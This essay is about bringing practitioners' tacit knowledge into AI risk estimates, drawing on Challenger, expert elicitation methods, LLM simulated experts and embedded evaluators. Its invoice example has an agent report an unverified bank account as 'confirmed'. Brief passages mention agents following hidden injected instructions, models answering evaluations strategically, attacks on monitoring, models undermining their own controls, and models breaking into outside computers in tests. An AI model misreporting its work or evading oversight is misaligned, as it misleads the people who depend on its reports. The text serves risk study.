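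The designers had expected hot gas never to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and noted that there was a second ring behind the first. The next flights went safely. When boosters came back with worse damage, the engineers did a new analysis and accepted somewhat more erosion. Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a warning sign because earlier occurrences did no harm. Nobody had to be reckless, because each time the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design.

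On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. The coldest launch until then, at 53°F, had produced the worst leak they had seen past an O-ring in that type of joint. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had been unable to quantify his concern and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Vaughan argues that in NASA's culture, engineers had to support their concerns with numbers, and a hunch carried little weight.

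In the Challenger case, engineers noticed a danger that the formal process could not take into account. But the same engineers had helped create the problem by signing off on the damaged O-rings after earlier flights, so NASA's officials could fairly ask what had changed.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a given flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

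NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011. It lost Challenger and then, in 2003, Columbia, which is about one loss per 68 missions. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The engineers clearly won that comparison, though it flatters them a little. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the risk was not constant. Columbia was lost because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing, and there is no sign that the engineers' 1 in 100 was based on foam. (Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and people at NASA had grown used to that too.)

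Feynman also reported estimates of the risk that the shuttle's main engines would fail. NASA's managers again put it at 1 in 100,000, and the engineers who reported to them put it at 1 in 300. An engineer at the company that made the engines estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. No shuttle was ever lost because of its main engines. The chance of getting through all 135 flights without such a loss was 64% if the risk was 1 in 300 per flight, but only about 13% if it was 1.5 in 100, the middle of the consultant's range. So the consultant was probably too pessimistic, at least about the engines as NASA later improved them. The manufacturer's engineer may have been right or too optimistic, but we can't tell which from the flight record.

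A run of successes is weak evidence that a system is safe. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even at the program's final rate of two losses in 135 flights, there was about a 70% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

### Agents that have not failed yet

Security researchers see the same process in how people use AI agents. Johann Rehberger, who finds vulnerabilities in AI products, argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that companies trust language models' output even though they know the models make mistakes and attackers can manipulate them. Teams then take the absence of a successful attack as a sign that their system is secure. The programmer Simon Willison predicted in January 2026 that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster. He included himself among the people who give agents far too much access to their computers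 and feel a bit safer each time nothing goes wrong.

A team might start by approving each command before its agent runs it. After a few weeks of harmless requests, the team lets the agent read files without approval, then edit them, then install software. At each step, the team compares the new permission with the last one, which caused no trouble.

Some of this is legitimate learning, because a team should trust a tool more as evidence accumulates, but only as much as the evidence supports. If an agent completes 300 runs without a serious failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. (At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) At a rate just under that, an agent that runs 1,000 times a week could still have nine or ten serious failures a week. The calculation also covers only accidents. If nobody has yet tried to attack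 the agent, the 300 runs contain no information about attacks.

AI teams are in a worse position to notice failures than NASA was. NASA's engineers could measure the damaged O-rings because they came back with the boosters, but an agent that obeys a hidden instruction and copies a file may leave nothing that anyone would recognize as damage.

AI companies can also get used to risks in their own testing. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software it was using to evaluate that same model. It did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams on tight deadlines may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the longer-term concern that researchers who leave hands-on work to AI could lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice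 its errors. If so, their judgments would become less reliable, but they would be just as confident in them.

### Where the errors come from

The term "insider bias" is too vague to be much use because it covers several causes that call for different remedies. For example, changing how employees are paid will not help if their judgment is biased because they have all read the same memo. The table lists five causes and, for each, two groups whose answers a company could compare.

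| Cause | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Pay and equity | Employees with large shareholdings and those with few or none |
| Loyalty | People who answer under their own names and people who answer anonymously |
| Selection | Current staff and people who left or turned down a job |
| Habituation | Veterans and newcomers who read the same logs |
| Shared information | People who have seen the internal discussion and people who have not |

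Other factors could affect each of these comparisons. Employees with few shares, for instance, have often worked at the company for less time. But the company could still use a large difference to decide where to investigate.

Financial interest can bias people's judgment even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a traffic-accident lawsuit. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn money by accurately predicting what a judge would award. When people knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. Much of the bias evidently arose as people read the evidence, which is why being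 paid for accuracy did not remove it. Employees whose savings are in company stock know their stake before they read any test result, so the same bias can affect how they judge their own system.

Loyalty can influence people who own no stock. The red-teamer in China whose boss hinted that he should let the defending team win still had to get along with his colleagues the following week. An employee who receives a message asking whether she really meant her answer might feel the same pressure. Unlike financial interest, loyalty may change what people say without changing what they believe, and anonymity helps only with changes in what they say.

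Selection changes a group's opinion even if no individual changes theirs. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think it takes unacceptable risks. If half of those 30 resign, as a few safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, the worried share falls from 30% to 18%, and a survey would show growing confidence. METR's second trial similarly lost its keenest AI users. Selection can also work in the other direction, since a company that advertises its concern for safety will attract people who already worry about AI.

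The experience and access that make insiders worth asking also lead to habituation and reliance on shared information. An engineer who has seen a thousand odd outputs has learned which ones are harmless, but may also have stopped noticing some that aren't. Staff who have all read the internal test results know more than outsiders, but are also more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

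The direction of these biases depends on the question. Anthropic's staff had an interest in saying that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, because that answer spared the company extra safety requirements. They also had an interest in saying that AI made them much more productive, because that is what the company sells. An exaggerated productivity gain would make the risk from automated research look larger than it is, so raising every risk estimate to correct for insider bias would make that error worse.

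### Alarm, and the biases of outsiders

Some insiders have reasons to exaggerate danger. A security analyst who dismisses a real intrusion may lose her job, while a false alarm wastes an hour of somebody's time. If a miss would hurt her 50 times as much as a false alarm, she should raise the alarm whenever she thinks the chance of an intrusion is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. That is a reasonable policy, but a manager who takes each alarm to mean "probably an attack" will be wrong most of the time. He also needs to ask her how likely she thinks an attack is.

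Safety researchers may also overrate the risks they study, because their budgets and standing depend on those risks and because many of them took the job out of worry. Companies can even benefit from alarm, since warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. This makes it hard to interpret changes in a company's risk estimates. In August, for example, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and had said it did not plan to release a more powerful internal model. Anthropic attributed the higher estimate to recent cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders can examine those incidents, which is a better way to judge the change than guessing whether it was marketing.

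Outside evaluators have interests of their own. They may win attention by finding serious problems, or keep their access by not finding too many. They are also not fully independent if they need a company's permission to publish. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use that right or redact anything, and METR wanted future agreements to drop the veto.

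METR's staff may also have a bias from their own research, because METR became known for finding that programmers overestimate AI and has some reason to keep finding it. In the survey of 349 workers, METR's staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group that METR examined. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the first trial and had corrected their estimates toward the truth. It also considers that they may have overcorrected, or that they may do different work.

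Ignorance may be a bigger problem for outsiders than bias. The economists and machine learning experts who made predictions about METR's first trial had detailed information about its design, and METR gave them an incentive to be accurate. Their errors were still about 14 percentage points larger than those of the programmers, who knew their own projects.

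## Getting practitioner knowledge into a risk estimate

The programmers in METR's first trial predicted their own speed better than outside experts did, but they were still badly wrong. A company assessing an AI system therefore needs what its practitioners know without simply adopting their conclusions. Outsiders can check a specific observation, such as the kind of task on which a model loses track of its instructions, but they had no way to check the conclusions that the 16 staff in Anthropic's survey mostly gave.

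To turn a hunch into a risk estimate, someone first has to draw out what the practitioner noticed and test it. Tests never supply every number a risk model needs, so someone also has to combine several people's estimates of the rest.

### An interview about one incident

Psychologists use the term "cognitive task analysis" for methods of finding out what people notice, know and decide while they work. One of the best known, the critical decision method, grew out of the interviews with fire officers. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in 1989. Experts asked how they do their job tend to give the textbook version, so the interviewer takes them through one real incident several times, looking for something different each time.

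Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an emailed invoice, looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's records, fills in the payment and asks a clerk to approve it. A clerk who has approved thousands of these payments tells the security team that the agent "feels off", but when they ask her how likely it is to cause a fraud, she has no idea.

The interviewer starts by asking for a time when her experience made a difference. She picks last Tuesday, when she refused to approve a $4,200 payment, though she didn't quite know why. She tells the story once, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt.

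They then build a timeline from her memory and the agent's log, and mark the points where she could have acted differently. The agent opened the email at 10:02, searched for the supplier at 10:03, and got an error because the database was down. It filled in the payment at 10:05 and asked for approval at 10:06. She had said the agent "rushed", but the log shows this run took longer than usual. Like the people in Polanyi's example who named the wrong syllables, she may have reacted to something real and explained it wrongly.

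Next, the interviewer asks about the cues: what she saw at 10:06, what she expected to see, and whether it reminded her of anything. She looks at the approval request again and notices that a familiar phrase is missing. The agent normally writes that the account "matches the supplier record". This time it wrote "account details confirmed", although it had found no record and had copied the account number from the invoice.

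Finally, the interviewer asks what a new clerk would have missed. A new clerk would have approved the payment, she says, because "confirmed" sounds reassuring. The interviewer also changes the facts and asks whether she would have refused if the payment had been $40. She admits that she would have approved it without reading the request, so the company now knows that her vigilance doesn't protect small payments.

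The vague feeling has become a claim that anyone can test: when the lookup fails, the agent sometimes takes the bank account from the invoice and reports it as confirmed. This matters because criminals put their own account numbers on invoices they send in the names of real suppliers.

To test the claim, the security team runs 50 old invoices through a copy of the agent twice, once with the database working and once with it switched off. A colleague who hasn't heard the clerk's theory checks the results. With the database working, the agent uses the company's records all 50 times. With it off, the agent stops and reports an error 38 times and uses the number on the invoice the other 12 times, a rate of 24% (95% confidence interval about 14% to 37%).

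The right number for a risk model depends on who causes the lookup to fail. If the database is down 1% of the time, the fault affects about 0.24% of ordinary payments. But suppose a misspelled supplier name also makes the lookup fail, and the agent then behaves the same way. A criminal who discovers this has a 24% chance of getting past the agent, 100 times the ordinary rate. A risk model that took its rate from the logs of ordinary payments would badly underestimate the risk at this step. The team can test whether a misspelled name has this effect with another 50 invoices.

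If the agent had never taken the account number from the invoice, the clerk's explanation would probably have been wrong. Her unease might still have come from something else, so the interviewer should ask about another incident, and about times when she wrongly suspected the agent. Militello's interviews with nurses included such cases.

### How good the interviews are

The best evidence for the critical decision method is that it uncovers cues nobody had written down, as it did with the nurses who recognized infections in newborns. There is also evidence that other people can learn from the results. In a 2013 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, Christina Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that training built on cognitive task analysis outperformed other training by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect that varied with the method and setting.

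Neither finding shows that a particular cue is accurate. Trainees can learn a false cue as thoroughly as a true one. Memory is also unreliable, and an interviewer who already suspects the database can easily lead the clerk to suspect it too. In the invoice case, the log partly guards against faulty memory, and using a colleague who doesn't know the theory guards against bias in judging the test. The interview is meant to produce a cue worth testing, and the experiment's results determine whether to keep it.

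A company doesn't have time to do this for every complaint, since one interview can take two hours and the experiment longer. It makes most sense when an experienced person has a persistent worry, the possible harm is serious, and someone can run a test within days.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The critical decision method needs a past incident, and a new AI system may not have had one. Klein's premortem, which he described in the Harvard Business Review in 2007, uses an imaginary failure instead. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons why. The leader then asks each person in turn for one reason, and repeats this until nobody has any left.

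Before launching the invoice agent, for example, the company could ask its staff to imagine that a year has passed and the agent has sent $2 million to criminals. The clerk might write that the database kept failing. An engineer might write that somebody raised the automatic approval limit just before a holiday and forgot to lower it.

The exercise partly addresses the worry that criticism will seem disloyal. An employee may look difficult if she criticizes a plan her boss supports, but here the boss has announced a failure and asked her to explain it. She also writes her answer before anyone speaks, so she can't adjust it to fit the discussion.

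The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein's article credits a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington with showing that people correctly identify 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagine it has already happened. But the experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. The results also depended on whether people treated the event as certain, rather than on whether they placed it in the past or the future.

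In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported an experiment in which people reviewed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Doing a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other exercises, such as listing arguments for and against it. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, as they often are, but the experiment didn't show that the less confident people were better at predicting what would go wrong.

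Premortems are therefore better suited to listing scenarios than to estimating probabilities. A risk model's total leaves out any scenario that nobody lists, so a ten-minute exercise that finds one new scenario can be worthwhile even if most of the suggestions are useless. The length of the list is no reason to raise the overall estimate, because participants were told to think of failures.

### Estimating in two rounds

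The company knows how its agent behaves when a lookup fails, but not how many criminals will send fake invoices next year. To estimate numbers like this, SaferAI's team used a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts give estimates in rounds and see anonymous feedback between rounds.

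In the "investigate" step, every expert gets the same background material and answers alone. Murray and colleagues asked four questions about each number: the best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay between those two. The last question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Most people find it hard to give a range they are exactly 90% sure of, so in IDEA they choose a range and then say how sure they are.

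The analyst must then make the ranges comparable. IDEA's usual method is to stretch them in proportion. Suppose the clerk expects 20 fake invoices next year and is 60% confident that the number will fall between 10 and 40. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5 to 50. SaferAI's team fitted probability curves to the answers instead.

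In the "discuss" step, the experts see each other's estimates and reasons so they can find out whether they disagree about the facts or understood the question differently. They don't have to reach a consensus. SaferAI held an online workshop for this step, led by superforecasters who questioned the experts about their reasoning. In the "estimate" step, everyone answers again in private, and the analyst aggregates these second answers.

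Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found some evidence that discussion helps. In *TASTE*, they asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with one another 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a different pair, so partners persuading each other can't by itself explain the increase. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal.

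The increase combines the effects of discussion and of dropping less confident answers, and people who agree can still all be wrong. But correcting a misreading is a clear gain, and it takes less effort than recruiting another expert.

Some odd estimates remained in SaferAI's study even after discussion. Murray and colleagues report that one expert estimated a risk factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave identical estimates for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's, as one might expect of people who take disagreement seriously. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the group could be wrong and the outlier right.

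SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight. It had no record of how accurate their earlier estimates had been, so it had no good basis for weighting them differently.

### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed a method in the 1980s and 1990s that creates such a record. In his "classical model", experts also answer test questions, called seed variables, whose answers the analyst knows. For each one, they usually give three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true answer.

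These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. The first step is to calculate

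I = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, pₖ is the expected share, and an empty interval counts as zero. With N test questions, the calibration score is

C = the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × I.

C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get results at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

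Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten test questions. The correct answers fall in Ana's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in Ben's 4, 1, 1 and 4 times. The expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | 2 × N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Eight of the ten true answers fell outside Ben's ranges, which were supposed to contain nine. He was far too sure of himself.

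An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke's model also rewards precision. The information score is the average over all questions of

Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the share of the background range that interval k covers. The background range runs from the lowest value any expert gave, or the true answer if that is lower, to the highest, plus 10% at each end. Take a background range from 0 to 100. If Ana gives the values 20, 50 and 80, she scores 0.23 on that question. If Ben gives 40, 50 and 60, he scores 1.15.

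Finally, an expert's weight is proportional to

calibration × information,

provided that the calibration score is above a cut-off. Experts below it get no weight at all. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions.

If Ana and Ben always gave ranges like these, Ana's product would be 0.83 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19 and Ben's would be about 0.000006. Even without a cut-off, Ana would get 99.997% of the weight. Ben's information score is five times Ana's, but his calibration score is about 160,000 times lower. In practice, calibration determines which experts get meaningful weight, and information mostly affects how that weight is divided among those who are reasonably well calibrated.

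With only ten questions, a single answer can change an expert's score substantially. If one of Ana's true answers moved from the third interval to the first, giving counts of 2, 4, 3, 1, her calibration score would fall from 0.83 to 0.31, and her weight relative to another good expert would fall by more than half. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Ten questions are still enough to identify someone as poorly calibrated as Ben.

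#### Questions that share an answer

The calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent. Suppose that all ten are about sales in different regions in the same year, and a recession nobody expected lowers all of them. Every expert's estimates will be too high on most questions. The score will count a sensible expert's single mistake, failing to foresee the recession, as a separate mistake on each of those questions.

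When Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three real social science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although conclusions about individual experts depended on how he modeled the connections between questions.

A simple correction is to divide 2 × N × I by the factor by which the number of questions overstates the evidence. If Ben's ten questions provided only as much evidence as five, his calibration score would rise from 0.000005 to about 0.003, which is hundreds of times higher but still low enough to make him look overconfident. Such a correction can noticeably change the weights of experts with middling scores. Calleo applied corrections between 1.25 and 2 to 45 published studies, and more than 5% of the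 weight shifted between experts in 29% to 44% of them.

### Does the weighting help?

Equal weighting is much simpler. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) traces it to Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who combined many people's guesses of the weight of an ox. Cooke's method is worth the extra work only if it does better than equal weighting.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 45 studies, and performance weighting did better in 44. But they scored the combined estimates on the same questions, and with the same formula, that they had used to set the weights, which favoured performance weighting.

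A fairer test scores the weights on questions that weren't used to calculate them. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in a 2017 paper. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good.

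Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting depends on what "better" means. Colson and Cooke multiplied calibration by information. On the held-out questions, performance weighting had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weighting but was about twice as informative, which makes its combined score roughly 1.5 times as high. A manufacturer planning its stock might welcome that trade-off. A company that wants to know whether a disaster is plausible should hesitate, because it gets narrower but less well-calibrated ranges, and the mistake it most wants to avoid is a range that wrongly leaves out the disaster.

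Other researchers are less impressed with performance weighting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites three studies in which equal weighting did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. Calleo also notes the criticism that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, which means experts can't be sure that stating their honest beliefs will maximize their expected score.

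The advantage of weighting probably depends on how much the experts differ in skill. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models rather than people. A plain average was competitive when all the models were strong, but weighting helped more when the group included some unreliable ones. A company that doesn't know whether its panel includes someone like Ben therefore has a good reason to ask test questions. It can use the results only to remove the clearly overconfident people, then weight the rest equally. This avoids giving nearly all the weight to whoever happened to do best on ten questions.

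### Test questions about things that haven't happened

Cooke's method fits best when there are many past examples of what is being estimated. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated how prices would change after Britain left the European Union, and the test questions were about past changes in food prices. The two tasks are clearly related, though someone good at estimating past price changes will not necessarily foresee the effects of Brexit.

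There is no list of past AI catastrophes from which to write test questions, so an analyst has to ask about something else, such as benchmark scores, which are plentiful. But predicting how many hacking puzzles a model will solve is a different skill from judging whether criminals will use it to attack hospitals. As Kahneman and Klein point out, someone can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Weights based on benchmark questions could therefore favor the people who follow benchmarks most closely.

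A good test question also needs an answer that the experts don't already know. This is hard to ensure when a panel includes both insiders and outsiders. If a question asks how a company's unreleased model did on an internal test, some staff may have seen the result. They would score very well because of their access, and the company would mistake this for good judgment.

Experts' estimates are also hard to check when the events are rare. If one expert puts the chance of an accident this year at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, an accident is very unlikely whichever of them is right. Ten such questions are too few to show who is more accurate. Questions about more common events could distinguish the experts, but wouldn't show who is better at estimating very small probabilities.

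Forecasting errors on different questions about AI are also likely to share a cause. If a new model turns out to be much better than expected, everyone may underestimate its scores on all ten benchmarks. Each additional benchmark therefore adds less information. Calleo calculates that if the errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

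Test questions are more promising for individual steps in a risk model. The company with the invoice agent could run tests on a dozen unrelated faults, keep the results secret, and ask the clerk, two engineers and an outside tester to predict the results. If the clerk does best, the company has a reason to give more weight to her estimates of how the agent will behave. It would need other questions, perhaps about past fraud attempts on similar companies, to decide whose estimate of the number of criminals to trust. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, it would be more honest to weight the experts equally and publish their individual estimates than to calculate weights from questions about something else.

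### AI models as substitute experts

Even equal weighting requires experts, and they are scarce. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. Jackson and colleagues report that people who understand both AI and the field where it might do harm are especially hard to find. This is why SaferAI had a language model play five invented security experts for most of its scenarios.

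Each simulated expert had a detailed background; one was a red-team leader with practical knowledge of what works against large companies. The simulated experts gave much lower estimates of quantities than the human experts, varied less among themselves, and were less consistent from one level of AI ability to the next. Their estimates of how much the AI system would help attackers sometimes fell as the tasks it could solve got harder, even though their instructions said it could also solve every easier task.

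Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on one of three cybersecurity benchmarks, gave a panel of five simulated experts the other scores and asked for the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

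This is impressive, but the panels needed the names of the agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the agent and benchmark names, the correlation turned negative on two benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names. The models were evidently relying on information about other AI systems. That is legitimate, but it is more like filling in a missing entry in a table than estimating how often an attack on a hospital will succeed.

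The simulated experts were also overconfident. They gave a plausible range with each estimate, but the true score fell inside it only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A risk model that did so would understate its uncertainty at every step.

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. In one study, experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while a second human panel's estimates differed from the first's by 16.6. The simulated panel was therefore well within the range of human opinion, but matching one panel is weak evidence of accuracy when two panels of experts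 disagree this much.

The models' estimates matched those of human experts less closely on unfamiliar questions. Both models estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimeters to sea levels by 2050 if the climate warmed quickly, while the human experts' median estimate was 120.

One large disagreement came from the wording of a question about ransom payments. The question came with two facts: 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two, although the question was only about victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit and ran the question again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The mistake was easy to find because the models had written down their reasoning, and repeating the question took little effort, whereas a human panel would have had to reconvene.

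Adding more personas to the same model adds little diversity to a panel. On the ransomware scenario, two personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona played by two different models differed by 4.8. After a round of feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. A company that wants independent errors should use several models from different developers, although even these may have learned from much of the same text.

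Jackson and colleagues note that this use of AI has a special problem because the system estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If AI models in general have a blind spot, a simulated panel will probably share it. They also worry that more capable models might recognize an evaluation and give biased or strategic answers. A company could guard against some of this by mixing questions with known answers in with the real ones, as in Cooke's method. Models can answer thousands of test questions overnight, so small samples would be less of a problem than with people. The analyst would have to make sure the models hadn't seen the answers in training.

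#### A test of research judgment

Judging research proposals is another task in which nobody can look up the right answer. Baig and colleagues turned their collection of scored proposals into a benchmark of 92 pairs and asked models to identify the proposal that experienced researchers had preferred in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the team estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

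Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from luck. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. A reader discussing *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had written very little and could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which idea is better.

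Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. This suggests that being good at carrying out tasks doesn't automatically make a model good at judging proposals, though there were too few pairs to tell which model is the better judge.

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is a similar task. No experiment can settle it, so a company can compare a model's answer only with the opinions of people who don't know the correct answer either.

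When a model investigates the clerk's suspicion that an agent is off, it can run an experiment, see the result and try another explanation. This is a reason to let it investigate before letting it replace her on a panel of experts. It could search the logs for other failed lookups, propose ten explanations and design an experiment to tell them apart. If it proposed a bad explanation, the next 50 invoices would probably show that it was wrong.

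## Who should hold and report insider knowledge

The company with the invoice agent could interview its clerks perfectly and still mislead everyone else by choosing only clerks who like the agent or publishing only the reassuring interviews. Anthropic had this kind of control over its survey of 16 staff, and outsiders learned about the flaws in the wording only because METR saw the questions.

Four features of an arrangement matter most: how much the assessor can see, who pays, who decides what to publish, and whether the assessor can stop a launch. For example, a journalist has full control over what to publish but sees little, while an employee may see almost everything but can publish almost none of it.

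### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for using them. Until recently, outsiders often got a model shortly before its release, too late to catch problems that arise during development or internal use. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model.

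In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team such access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

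OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

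OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short of the promise.

An agreed scope lets a small team examine a system thoroughly in six weeks. But an assessor whose scope covered only the invoice agent's error rate might never have read the approval requests that lacked the familiar phrase.

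There is some evidence that outsiders with access find problems insiders miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found some.

Even preparing records for outsiders can uncover incidents that an internal search missed. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as severe.

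### What METR found in October and November

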